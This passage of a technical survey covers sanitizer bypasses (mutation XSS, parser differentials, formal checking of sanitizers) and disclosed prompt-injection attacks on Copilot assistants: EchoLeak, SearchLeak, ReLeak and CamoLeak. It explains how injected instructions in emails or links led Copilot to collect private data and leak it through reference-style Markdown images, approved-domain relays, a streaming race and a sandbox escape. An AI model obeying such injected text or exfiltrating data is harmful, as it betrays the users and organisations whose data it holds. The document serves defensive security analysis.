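Coercion happened in DOMPurify when it ran with version 19 of jsdom, which simulates a browser on a server. DOMPurify correctly treated an escaped image tag as text, but in certain circumstances jsdom decoded the escapes when it converted the parsed document back to HTML. Sanitizing therefore turned harmless text into a real image tag with a script attached.

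Of the 12 million fragments, 855,290 ran their script in at least one browser without being sanitized. Another 19,843, or about one in 600 of the total, ran it only after a sanitizer had processed them. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary text, because MutaGen made every fragment by disguising an attack. But the result means that checking the input before sanitizing can't replace checking the output.

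### Elements that no server can parse reliably

The `noscript` element accounted for four of the bypasses. Its contents are a fallback for browsers that don't run scripts, so a browser parses them as markup if scripts are off and as plain text if they are on. A server has no such setting, and it is safe for a sanitizer to parse as if scripts are on, since an attack needs them. Only the abandoned Caja-based libraries did this by default. The same quirk had led to a well-publicized hole in Google's search bar in 2019.

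Even a sanitizer that followed the HTML standard perfectly would sometimes be wrong, because browsers don't always follow it. When a string was assigned to `innerHTML`, Firefox kept parsing it as SVG after certain HTML tags that should have ended the SVG content. Of the uncleaned and cleaned fragments assigned to `innerHTML`, 497,941 ran in Firefox, compared with about 668,900 in each of the other two browsers. But some attacks that ran in Firefox were harmless in Chromium, and one of them got past HtmlSanitizer.

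It was unclear whether HtmlSanitizer's maintainer or Mozilla should fix the problem. A workaround in the sanitizer would damage content for people whose browsers follow the standard, but leaving the sanitizer unchanged would expose Firefox users. The maintainer acknowledged the problem, and Mozilla had not yet resolved it when the paper appeared.

### How maintainers responded

Most maintainers fixed what Klein and Johns reported. Of the 16 bypasses on their list, which excludes the Caja-based libraries, maintainers had resolved five and published security advisories for another six. The jsdom flaw already had a fix. Maintainers had acknowledged three more, and one had only been reported. The maintainers of rgrove/sanitize adopted a general fix and began escaping all text.

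Fixing a library did not always protect the applications that used it. Updating DOMPurify on a server did not update jsdom, which is installed separately, and jsdom's developers had no reason to announce a parsing error as a security problem. Klein and Johns therefore searched public code for the dangerous combination of DOMPurify and an old jsdom, and alerted the projects they found, including ones from Mozilla and Grafana Labs. The Caja-based libraries had about 41 million downloads but no maintainers, so the researchers could only look for their users. One Adobe project switched to another sanitizer as a result.

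A flaw in a shared component can also affect many sanitizers written in the same language. Sonar's *Sanitize Client-Side* traces a set of bypasses in most PHP sanitizers to one fault in how they parsed HTML.

### Sanitizers that web developers write themselves

Many developers don't use a library. In *Hand Sanitizers in the Wild* (2022), Klein, Barber and colleagues searched the 20,000 most popular websites for sanitizing functions in the pages' own JavaScript. They used a modified Firefox that marks any text an attacker could control, such as part of a page's address, and records every operation on it until the page uses it as HTML or code.

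The researchers found 817 different sanitizers on 1,415 domains and could analyse 705. Of these, 88 (12.5%) were insecure where the site used them. The researchers could still test 78 of the 88 on live sites, and they bypassed 40 by getting their own script to run. In many of the other cases, unrelated code on the page happened to block the attack. They had also switched off a Firefox feature that encodes special characters in URLs, so some of the 40 attacks might fail in an ordinary modern browser.

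The failure rates of one in eight for handwritten functions and nine in 11 for libraries aren't directly comparable, because the two studies set different tasks. A library has to keep harmless markup in any text it receives, and it counted as bypassed if even one of 12 million fragments succeeded. Most of the handwritten functions only had to make text safe for one particular spot, which may only require escaping a quotation mark. They can become unsafe if the code around them changes. Of the 480 sanitizers that prepared text for an HTML attribute, only 87 handled every character that OWASP recommends.

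Several of the broken sanitizers created the forbidden markup they were meant to remove. One deleted certain tags in a single pass, so an attacker could split a forbidden tag around a decoy, and deleting the decoy would join the pieces. Its author had added further replacements as a safeguard, but they searched for plain strings, and in JavaScript such a replacement changes only the first match. Another function, from a preliminary study, would have worked if its two deletions had been in the opposite order.

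Klein concluded that developers should use sanitizers with a real HTML parser, and the 2024 study then tested that advice. A real parser prevents many crude mistakes, but one running on a server still parses some HTML differently from the browser.

### Cleaning twice, and cleaning in a different order

Some of these mistakes are detectable without a browser. A sanitizer S is idempotent if cleaning twice gives the same result as cleaning once:

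**S(S(x)) = S(x) for every text x.**

The single-pass "cat" filter fails this test on "cacatt", because a second pass deletes the "cat" that the first one created. Two sanitizers A and B are commutative if their order makes no difference:

**A(B(x)) = B(A(x)) for every text x.**

Deleting "cat" and deleting "dog" are not commutative. With "cadogt", deleting "cat" first leaves "cat", as before, but deleting "dog" first leaves nothing.

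Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues tested for these properties in *Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK* (2011) because some of the team had earlier found a large web application that often applied the same sanitizer twice and combined different sanitizers in varying orders.

BEK is a small programming language for sanitizers. A BEK program reads text one character at a time and can store only a fixed number of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the last character was a backslash. This restriction allows BEK to convert the program into a finite-state transducer, a machine with a limited number of states that reads a character, writes zero or more characters and moves to its next state. BEK labels each move with a condition, such as "any letter", so the machine stays small even though Unicode has tens of thousands of characters.

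To test whether a sanitizer S is idempotent, BEK builds a machine that applies S twice, then checks whether its output always matches that of S. To test whether two sanitizers commute, it builds one machine for each order and compares them. The results hold for inputs of every length. If the machines differ, BEK produces an input on which their outputs differ.

Of the 24 programs the team tested for idempotence, 19 (about 79%) passed. The 17 filters from Internet Explorer 8 all passed, but only two of the other seven programs did.

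The commutativity figure also needs careful reading. The team compared seven versions of a function that escapes text for HTML, three of them written by freelancers hired for the purpose. Only 28.6% of the pairs commuted, meaning that they gave the same result in either order. Those pairs all came from four versions that BEK had found to behave identically, so they were certain to commute, and no two versions that behaved differently did.

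A sanitizer can be idempotent and commute with other sanitizers without being safe, since a function that changes nothing has both properties. Lacking one of them doesn't always make a sanitizer dangerous either. The usual HTML escape is not idempotent, because it turns `&` into `&amp;` and a second pass escapes the new ampersand again, but this normally just leaves stray codes on the screen. The tests are still useful because a failure shows that cleaning the text twice, or changing the order of the sanitizers, could alter the output.

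BEK can also check whether any input would make a sanitizer produce a given attack string. Hooimeijer and colleagues tried this on seven escaping functions, with strings from a public collection of XSS attacks. None of the functions could produce a string meant for the body of a page, but all except one could produce at least one string meant for an attribute. Each check of the whole set took less than 40 seconds. Translating a sanitizer into BEK by hand took several hours, however, so Klein, Barber and colleagues built an automatic method for their survey. *Certified Symbolic Finite Transducers* (2025) continues the work on BEK's underlying machinery.

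### What string solvers can decide about mutation XSS

After sanitizing text, a page may join it to other text, clean it again and assign the result to `innerHTML`, where the browser decodes some of the escapes. A string solver takes a list of such steps and searches for a text that satisfies all of them. Lin and Barceló (2015), in *String Solving with Word Equations and Transducers*, studied whether a solver could find mutation XSS this way.

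One of their examples is a button whose click runs a line of JavaScript containing text from a stranger. The developer escapes the text for HTML and then for JavaScript. In simplified form, the steps are:

1. x = H(input), where H escapes text for HTML.
2. y = J(x), where J escapes text for JavaScript.
3. z = a · y · b, where a and b are the fixed markup around the text and the dots mean joining.
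4. page = D(z), where D is the browser's decoding.
5. page matches a known attack pattern.

If some input satisfies all five, the page may be vulnerable, and here one does. H turns a quotation mark into a code, so J has no quotation mark to escape. D then restores the mark, which ends the developer's text early and lets the rest run as script. If J runs before H, no input matches the pattern. The example also shows why it matters whether two escapes commute, even when each works correctly.

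Lin and Barceló proved that no program can solve every problem that uses both joining and transducers, but that a program can solve every "straight-line" one, in which each step defines a new text only from earlier ones. All of their mutation XSS examples have this form. In the worst case, the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem, but a narrower class that still includes the examples needs much less.

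A negative result rules out only the attack pattern in the last step, and because patterns tend to match some harmless texts, a positive result can be a false alarm.

### Why these proofs don't cover a real browser

Both systems omit the browser or greatly simplify it. Lin and Barceló's D only decodes escaped characters. It doesn't move a heading out of a table, drop a nested form or change an element's namespace, so it doesn't cover the DOMPurify bypasses of 2019 and 2020. A transducer is also a poor fit for these changes because it has a fixed number of states, while an HTML parser keeps a list of open elements that grows as the markup nests more deeply.

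Hooimeijer and colleagues would have liked to model a browser's whole parser and check whether any text could pass a sanitizer and still run a script. They found that even WebKit's function for decoding JavaScript escapes needed features that BEK lacked. They thought they could add those features, but decoding escapes is a much smaller job than building a page tree.

The result can depend on information that isn't in the text, such as which browser the user has, whether scripts are on, and where the application inserts the string. A proof has to fix all of these in advance, and it holds only if whoever translated the sanitizer into the formal model made no mistakes. BEK reduces the risk of translation mistakes by letting developers write a sanitizer in BEK, check it, and then convert it to JavaScript or C#.

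Tests in real browsers don't need these assumptions, but they cover only the inputs tested. MutaGen produced no style rules, for example, and another vulnerability in rgrove/sanitize involved them. Sanitize-html and loofah may have bypasses that weren't among the 12 million fragments tested.

Mohammadi, Chu and Lipford combined the two approaches in a unit-testing tool. It identifies attacks that could work at a particular spot in a page and runs them in a browser component, simulating clicks when an attack needs one. The tool found a previously unknown flaw in iTrust, an open-source medical application.

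Klein and Johns suggest that browser makers publish a reference parser that others could test their own parsers against. Meanwhile, the two researchers were turning the fragments that parsers disagreed on into cases for Web Platform Tests, a shared test suite whose scores the major browser makers watch.

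## EchoLeak: a link filter that missed a second way to write links

Markdown is much simpler than HTML, but two programs can still read it differently. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security start-up Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal a company's private data by sending one email to an employee. The attack worked through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it recognized only one of the two main ways to write a link in Markdown. Aim Labs named the attack EchoLeak, and vulnerability databases list it as CVE-2025-32711.

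### How a stranger's email reached the model

Only a company's own employees can use its Copilot, so the attacker could not type anything into it. But before Copilot answers a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. Anyone who knows the employee's email address can send text to that mailbox.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives Aim Labs' own account of the attack. It had to get past three defences, in this order:

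1. A classifier searched incoming text for injected instructions, to keep them away from the model.
2. A filter redacted external links and images in the model's answer.
3. A CSP limited the domains from which the browser could load images.

The email got past the classifier by addressing its instructions to the human recipient. It never mentioned Copilot or AI, so it looked like an ordinary request from one person to another. Ravia considers such emails inherently hard to detect and says good collections of real injections for training a classifier are scarce. Microsoft calls its classifier probabilistic and says it designs its products so that an injection that gets through does no harm. In this case, that protection depended on the link filter and the CSP.

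Copilot also had to retrieve the email. Aim Labs wrote a long message with sections on common office topics, such as staff leave, and repeated the instructions in every section. Retrieval systems often split long documents into pieces and search each piece separately, so questions on several topics could bring up part of the email. Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything, though the victim did have to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email.

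The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address. That context could include the earlier conversation, internal files and Teams chats. Aim Labs coined the term "LLM scope violation" for attacks in which text from outside an organization makes a model draw on data from inside it. Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, doubts that this needs its own name. A model receives the question, the company's files and the stranger's email as one continuous text and cannot account for where each part came from. Willison had already seen similar leaks in about a dozen products.

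### Inline and reference-style links

An inline link has its address immediately after the text that the reader sees:

`[opening hours](https://example.com/hours)`

A reference-style link has a label there instead, and the address stands elsewhere in the document, next to the same label:

```
Check the [opening hours][1] before you visit.

[1]: https://example.com/hours
```

A converter turns both ways of writing a link into the same HTML element, so the reader sees the same clickable words. The line with the address doesn't appear on the screen.

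The code-hosting site GitHub publishes a specification for its dialect of Markdown that describes how a parser connects the two parts. The parser first goes through the whole document to find the paragraphs, lists and other blocks, collecting the definitions of labels. It then looks for links inside the paragraphs. It turns square brackets into a link if their label matches a definition, ignoring capitalization, and otherwise leaves them as ordinary text. A program that examines only a single sentence therefore can't determine whether the sentence contains a reference-style link.

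Copilot's filter and the chat window's renderer formed a parser differential. The filter looked for external links in the inline notation, found none, and passed the answer on unchanged. The renderer followed the reference to its definition and created a link to the attacker's server. In the safety condition's terms, P(x) contained nothing forbidden but C(y) contained a forbidden link, even though y was identical to x. This is a survival failure, like the toy filter that misses "c-at". The public accounts don't show the filter's code. It may have used a simple search pattern or a parser that covered only part of Markdown, but the effect would be the same in either case.

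Reference-style links are a standard feature of Markdown, included in Gruber's original description, whereas many of the HTML sanitizers' failures involved rare elements or odd repair rules. But people use reference-style links much less than inline ones. *Inline Markdown links* (Snell, 2021) quotes Gruber as saying that inline links are "overwhelmingly more popular", although he prefers the reference style because it is easier to read. According to Willison, Microsoft forgot to apply its filter to the lesser-known format.

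Adding one more pattern would not have been enough, because reference-style links have two shorter forms in which the visible text also serves as the label. Ravia reports that Copilot's filter missed all three forms. According to GitHub, Gruber introduced the shortest one in a test version of his Markdown program but never added it to the official description, so a developer working from that description would not know about it. Markdown dialects also differ. For instance, Gruber's description allows a space between the link text and the label, but GitHub's specification does not. A filter written for Markdown in general may therefore interpret links differently from the renderer that displays the answer.

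Link redaction is the kind of fixed rule that Microsoft calls deterministic, but its guarantee covered only the links that the filter recognized.

### Why an image needed no click

Aim Labs' attack worked with a reference-style link, but only if the victim clicked it. An image would remove the need for a click, as it had in the 2023 attack on Bing Chat. Markdown images can be written in the same two ways as links, and Copilot's filter also missed the reference-style version. The model could therefore put the private text into the address of a reference-style image.

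The victim would have had little reason to be suspicious. According to the academic case study *EchoLeak*, the result would have looked like an ordinary broken image. Copilot normally names its sources, which might have drawn attention to the strange email. But the email asked its recipient, for compliance reasons, not to refer to it, and the model left it out.

At this point the third defence worked. The CSP did not list the attacker's domain, so the browser refused to request the image.

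### A relay through an approved domain

A CSP checks where the browser sends a request. It doesn't control what the receiving server does next. If a service on an approved domain will fetch any address that a request contains, an attacker can use it as a relay:

1. The model writes an image whose address belongs to the approved service. This address contains a second one, which names the attacker's server and includes the private text.
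2. The browser finds the service's domain on the list and sends the request.
3. The service reads the second address and fetches it from its own server.
4. The attacker's server records the request, including the private text.

Many ordinary features need a service like this, for example to show a preview of a web page mentioned in a chat. Aim Labs therefore had many places to look for one. The CSP that Ravia reproduces has 29 different entries for images, 11 of which allow every subdomain of a site, and it covers services such as SharePoint, Teams and Bing.

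Aim Labs tried SharePoint first. Attackers can have their own SharePoint sites, but SharePoint no longer lets a site's developers run their own code on the server, so having a site was not enough to collect the data. The researchers then found a SharePoint function that fetches outside content to embed in a page. It worked as a relay only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A similar service in Teams did not require an invitation, and the researchers used it to complete the attack.

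Willison describes the Teams service as an open redirect, a page that sends the browser on to any address it receives. Ravia describes a relay, where the server fetches the address itself. The difference matters for defence because the browser checks a redirected request against the page's CSP, but the CSP has no effect on requests made by a server. The application's developers can remove the relay's domain from the CSP's list of allowed domains, or the people who run the relay can restrict what it fetches.

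Even a sanitizer that understood every Markdown notation could have trouble with a relay. Copilot's filter was supposed to let internal links through, and the relay was at a Microsoft address. After parsing the link correctly, the filter would still have needed a rule for recognizing that the address led somewhere else. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, SearchLeak, a later attack on Copilot, also got a server to make a request on the attacker's behalf.

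### From the January report to the June disclosure

Adir Gruss, co-founder and technology chief of the start-up Aim Labs, told Fortune that the company spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot before it found the flaw. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft attempted a first fix in April and discovered further problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May. Microsoft changed its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs waited until the fix was complete and published its findings on June 11, 2025, the same day as the official vulnerability notice.

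Gruss called the five months "on the (very) high side" for such a repair. He attributed the delay partly to the problem being new, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. The discoveries in May suggest that the repair also took so long because the first fix did not cover everything.

GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both organizations judged that the attack is easy, works over a network, needs no action by the user and exposes confidential data. Microsoft scored it higher because it judged that the damage could extend beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could also alter some data. The record classifies the flaw as a failure to neutralize special elements in output that another component will interpret.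 This description fits the link filter's failure well, but it is broad enough to cover the prompt injection too.

Nobody has reported an attack on a real customer. Microsoft told Fortune that it had fixed the problem before customers were affected, Aim Labs knew of no victims, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on June 14. Victims would have been unlikely to notice a leak. Microsoft could more easily look for one because the relayed requests passed through its service, but its public statement did not explain how it had ruled out earlier attacks.

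The case study's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that the researchers made it work against a product in use. Embrace The Red had already demonstrated leaks in Bing Chat and ChatGPT in 2023, so the study goes too far when it describes earlier prompt injection attacks as largely theoretical. Ravia claims more narrowly that attacks before EchoLeak either needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious document or could take only very limited data.

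### Which proposed fixes would have closed the gap

The case study proposes many defences and includes a matrix of which ones would stop which parts of the attack. It says that a tick means full coverage "in our tests", but its limitations section says that the researchers ran no experiments. The ticks are therefore judgements, and some are hard to accept. For example, one tick marks a list of approved addresses as stopping the relay, although EchoLeak's relay was on a list of approved domains.

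Two of the proposals could have closed the parser differential. One is to sanitize the answer after the converter has turned it into HTML, as GitHub does with its users' text. By then an inline link and a reference-style link are the same element with the same attribute, so the filter can treat them alike. This exposes the filter to HTML's parsing problems, but the allowlist suggested in the study contains only links, emphasis and plain images, which excludes the elements that caused most of the trouble in DOMPurify.

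The other is to restrict answers to a safe subset of Markdown. This works only if the sanitizer turns everything outside the subset into plain text, or displays the answer from the same syntax tree it checked. If it only searches for forbidden notations and deletes them, as the old filter did, any notation missing from its list will still get through, even if the list is longer.

Most of the other proposals leave the differential in place and add a filter, such as a second model that reviews answers, a scanner for passwords and personal data, or a check for long, random-looking strings that might be encoded secrets. These could catch some leaks, but each has to recognize the private text or the attack, and an attacker can try to disguise either one. The case study also reports that Microsoft began stripping reference-style links and images from outside content. This may stop a model from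 copying such a link out of an email. But the model in EchoLeak assembled its address from private data while writing the answer, so an input filter could not have found the finished link in the email.

Marking untrusted text to stop the model from following instructions in it has a similar weakness. Microsoft's technique for this, Spotlighting, puts markers around or throughout the text, or encodes all of it. Microsoft classes it as probabilistic because the model may still follow the instructions.

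A few proposals would have stopped the attack at another step without fixing the differential. One would bar Copilot from using emails from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal matters, so the stranger's instructions and the company's data would not have been in the same prompt. The study says EchoLeak would then fail "by design", yet its matrix marks a milder version, which uses only internal sources by default, as failing to stop a zero-click leak. The drawback is that Copilot would sometimes ignore an email the user needs, such as one from a new customer.

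A stricter CSP would have stopped the image only if it had excluded the Teams service. The study recommends allowing only the application's own domains, but Microsoft could easily count Teams as one of them. Its advice on securing relays concentrates on blocking requests to private networks and long chains of redirects, but EchoLeak's relay only had to contact an ordinary public server. The study briefly mentions removing the parameters from approved addresses, which would have worked better here because the relay received the attacker's address in a parameter.

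The study also proposes a proxy that loads an image only if its address has a valid, unexpired signature. A model without the signing key could not produce a valid signature, so the proxy would have blocked the relay even on an approved domain, as long as the application did not automatically sign every address the model wrote. Neither the proxy nor a stricter CSP for images would have stopped Aim Labs' first version of the attack, in which the victim clicked a reference-style link.

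## SearchLeak: a sanitizer that ran after the image had loaded

A year after EchoLeak, researchers found another way to get private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. This time the sanitizer did neutralize the dangerous markup, but only after the browser had sent the data. The data-security company Varonis described the attack in *SearchLeak*, published on June 15, 2026. It worked on Copilot Enterprise Search, which answers questions from a company's emails, meetings and files. Vulnerability databases list the flaw as CVE-2026-42824.

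### An answer that arrives in pieces

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and a long answer can take half a minute. Most chat applications stream the answer, which means they send each piece to the browser as soon as the model produces it. The user can start reading before the answer is finished.

The browser processes the answer as it arrives. An incomplete image tag has no effect, but the browser requests the image as soon as the closing bracket arrives.

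The safety condition in the first section assumed that the sanitizer hands over one finished string, y. With streaming, the browser receives a series of versions y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ, each a little longer than the one before, and it acts on all of them. The condition becomes:

**C(yᵢ) contains nothing forbidden, for every i from 1 to n.**

Checking only the last version is not enough, because the application can't undo everything that earlier versions caused. It can remove a word or a picture from the screen, but it can't recall a request that has already reached someone else's server.

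### From the click to the leak

Copilot Enterprise Search, like many search pages, read search terms from the page's address. It passed them to the model as a prompt and ran that prompt as soon as the page opened. An attacker could write instructions into a link and send it to an employee by email or chat. Varonis calls this parameter-to-prompt injection. It resembles a kind of XSS in which a website copies a script from a link's address into its own page.

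The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so phishing filters were unlikely to block it. The attacker's text also reached the model where the user's question normally goes. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the instructions were in a stranger's email, which a classifier could at least examine as outside material.

Varonis had already used the technique against Copilot Personal, the consumer version, in an attack called Reprompt. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. The Varonis researchers were surprised that the technique still worked in the Enterprise version, which is supposed to have additional safeguards.

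In the published example, the instructions told Copilot to find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image. Events then took place in this order:

1. Copilot searches the mailbox and begins streaming its answer.
2. The model writes the image tag. The browser adds the image to the page and sends a request to the address in the tag, which includes the subject line.
3. The model finishes the answer.
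4. The sanitizer wraps the answer as code, and the browser now displays the tag as text.

The victim might notice an odd-looking answer, but the data would already be gone.

Varonis classifies the flaw as a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first. Making the sanitizer faster would not have helped, though, because it did not start until the answer had ended, while the browser reacted as soon as the tag was complete.

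The sanitizer's rule was sound. A `code` element alone doesn't stop a browser from parsing the markup inside it, so Copilot must have escaped the tag or inserted it as plain text. Either method works, and Varonis' screenshots show the tag as harmless text in the finished answer. The problem was an earlier C(yᵢ), which was unsafe even though C(yₙ) was safe. This differs from both failures of the toy "cat" filter because here the filter deletes the word correctly, but only after the reader has read it.

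Ordinary testing can easily miss this kind of fault, because the output looks right when a developer gives the sanitizer a complete answer. To catch it, the developer would have to stream the answer into a real browser and record every request the browser makes.

Varonis considers timing flaws in sanitizers an old, well-documented problem and prompt injection the new element. But streaming also makes the old mistake much easier to make. A site receives a forum comment in full before showing it to other users, so it has an obvious point at which to clean it. A streamed answer is displayed as the model generates it, so the user has already seen most of it by the time it is complete.

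### Bing's image search as the relay

Copilot's CSP took effect before an image loaded, so it would have blocked one from the attacker's own server. But it allowed images from every subdomain of Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

Bing lets people search with a picture by supplying its address, which Bing's servers fetch to analyse the picture. This made Bing a relay, like the Teams service in EchoLeak. The image tag pointed to Bing and included the attacker's address for Bing to fetch, and that address contained the subject line.

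Bing was already on the list of permitted image sources that Aim Labs published with EchoLeak in 2025. Varonis advises security teams to check such lists for any domain that fetches URLs on request. That is a lot of work when one entry covers all the subdomains of a search engine, because any of the engine's features could be a relay and the list's maintainers may not know them all.

Microsoft could have stopped the attack by repairing any one of the three weaknesses. Without the injected prompt, the attacker could not have put an image tag in the answer. An earlier sanitizer would have made the tag harmless, and without the relay, the CSP would have blocked the request. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record of the flaw, describes it as fully mitigated and requiring no action from customers, but does not specify which of the three weaknesses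 the company repaired.

### How serious the flaw was

An email's subject line can contain a one-time login code or a password reset notice. The Next Web points out that such codes often remain valid for several minutes, which gives an attacker time to use them. Dor Yardeni, a research director at Varonis, said in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) that the attack could reach essentially everything the user can access, including documents and meeting data. This follows from the fact that Copilot searches with the user's permissions, although Varonis's published example took only a subject line.

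Microsoft labels the flaw "Critical" on its own severity scale but gives it 6.5 out of 10 (medium) on CVSS, the standard scoring system. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) attributes the word "critical" to Varonis and contrasts it with Microsoft's 6.5, but Varonis was repeating Microsoft's label.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored the flaw at 7.5, which counts as high. The Next Web disputed this, reporting that the NVD entry showed 6.5, the same score Microsoft gave. But the change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a page on a vulnerability-tracking site, lists two assessments, Microsoft's from June 4 and another from June 8. vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026) also attributes the 7.5 to the NVD.

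The two assessments differ only on whether the attack requires an action by the user. Microsoft judged that it does, and the NVD disagreed. Microsoft's judgment fits the attack Varonis described, since the victim had to click a link. With EchoLeak, Microsoft's score had been the higher of the two.

None of these scores reflects the sanitizer's timing. Microsoft's record classifies the flaw as command injection, which describes the prompt in the link. A developer searching vulnerability records by category for sanitizers that run too late would therefore not find SearchLeak.

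Microsoft recorded no exploitation of the flaw. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, describes SearchLeak as a research demonstration with no reported attacks.

### Cleaning a streamed answer in time

Varonis recommends sanitizing the text when the browser renders it, not "as a post-processing step". Taken literally, this would rule out the simplest repair, which is to buffer the answer until the model has finished, clean the whole text and only then display it. This is still post-processing, but it would have stopped SearchLeak because the cleaning happens before the display.

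Buffering restores the original safety condition because the browser receives only one version. It works with any sanitizer, including a corrector model that has to read the whole answer before judging it. However, the user has to wait for the full answer. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, an answer of 1,500 tokens takes 30 seconds to appear, whereas streaming would show the first words almost immediately. That delay hardly matters for a report that an agent prepares overnight, but it would make a chat feel slow.

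A sanitizer that cleans every complete text perfectly can still be unsafe if it cleans each piece as it arrives to avoid the delay. The text can be split anywhere, including the middle of a tag. If the toy filter receives "ca" and then "t", it passes both pieces, and the reader sees "cat".

Escaping is an exception. An escaping function H that replaces special characters one at a time gives the same result wherever the text is cut:

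**H(ab) = H(a)H(b) for any two pieces a and b.**

An application can safely stream an answer in escaped form and add the formatting after a final check. Until then, the user sees asterisks instead of bold type, and no tables, working links or images.

To show formatting from the start, the application can clean the whole answer so far whenever a piece arrives, and replace what is on the screen with the result. The filter would then catch "cat" when the "t" arrived. This costs computing time, because the sanitizer processes the early pieces again and again. For an answer of n pieces, it processes

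**1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2**

pieces in total. With 1,000 pieces that is 500,500, compared with 1,000 if it cleaned the answer once. The application can reduce the work by updating the screen a few times a second instead of at every token, which adds a delay that few users would notice.

The application can also clean only the paragraph that the model is currently writing. This saves more work but causes trouble with reference-style links, whose addresses may come at the end of the answer. The application must then either clean the earlier paragraph again or leave the link as ordinary text.

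Another approach is to hold back incomplete markup. The application displays ordinary words immediately, but when the model opens a link or tag, the application waits until it closes, sanitizes it as a unit and then displays it. The wait is usually a fraction of a second for a link, but it could be several seconds for a table or a long formula. If the closing mark never comes, the application eventually has to show the characters as text.

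An application that holds back markup until a tag is complete also has to sanitize the tag before passing it to the browser. In SearchLeak, the image tag was already complete when the browser acted on it, so waiting for the complete tag without sanitizing it would still have leaked the data. The application also has to detect where each tag ends, and if it places the end differently from the browser, that creates another parser differential.

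A less disruptive compromise would be to stream the text but load no images until the final check has passed. Users would only see images slightly later. In SearchLeak, the sanitizer would have turned the image tag into text before the browser requested the image. The application would still have to recognize every kind of markup that makes a browser fetch a file. It would also have to check ordinary links separately, because a user can click one while the answer is still arriving.

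### ReLeak: three more routes out of Copilot

On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three further attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The work came from Cato AI Labs, which was called Aim Labs when it found EchoLeak. Its parent company at the time, Aim Security, has since become part of the network security company Cato Networks.

Like EchoLeak, each attack began with instructions in a stranger's email, which the victim did not have to open. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the researchers got past Microsoft's defences by making the instructions look like legitimate requests. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that AI agents directed by the researchers wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempts.

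Cato reported the three flaws between July 29 and August 20. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, gives the date on which Microsoft fixed each one:

| Where Copilot put the private data | What sent it out | Part of the displayed answer? | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The address of an image (CVE-2026-124115) | The user's browser, then Bing | Yes | November 15 |
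| A link in a file that Copilot created (CVE-2026-124132) | Microsoft's background processing of files | No | November 11 |
| A program that Copilot ran (CVE-2026-78501) | The program itself | No | September 17 |

The image attack closely resembled SearchLeak. The browser automatically loaded an image in Copilot's answer, and Bing passed the data on. Antipov notes that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but required a click. Cato reported the new flaws nearly eight weeks, and possibly longer, after Microsoft recorded SearchLeak as fully mitigated, so the earlier repair had not closed every route through Bing. The route used by the image attack stayed open until mid-November.

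In the second attack, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with private data in its address, and saved it to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services. Microsoft's servers then followed the link while processing the file. In Cato's tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the chat ended, even if nobody opened the file. Because a file-processing service made the request, neither a sanitizer in the chat window nor a CSP in the browser could have stopped it. Microsoft would have had to check the links as Copilot wrote the file, or prevent the service from following them.

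The third attack used Copilot's ability to write and run Python programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, allows no network traffic in or out. The researchers broke that isolation, and a program in the sandbox sent the data directly to an outside server, without another program having to interpret Copilot's text. This flaw has a CVSS score of 8.6, revised from 7.4, according to Antipov.

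Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that Cato had no indication that anyone had used these attacks against a real customer. But Faisal quotes the company's verdict that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, and its explanation that Copilot still could not reliably distinguish untrusted content from legitimate instructions.

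## CamoLeak: image addresses rewritten by GitHub's proxy

EchoLeak and SearchLeak put the stolen text in the address of an image. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a leak through images whose addresses contained no private text. Omer Mayraz, a researcher at the company, found it in June 2025 in Copilot Chat, GitHub's programming assistant. GitHub keeps outside images on its pages but rewrites their addresses to go through its own proxy, Camo. Camo's checks worked correctly throughout the attack.

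### Why GitHub rewrites image addresses

GitHub built Camo in 2010 to stop browsers from warning visitors about unencrypted images on its encrypted pages. The images came from sites without encryption and appeared in users' comments and project descriptions. According to GitHub's *Sidejack Prevention Phase 3* (2010), the site began to change each image's address while converting Markdown to HTML, so that the browser would request the image from GitHub over an encrypted connection.

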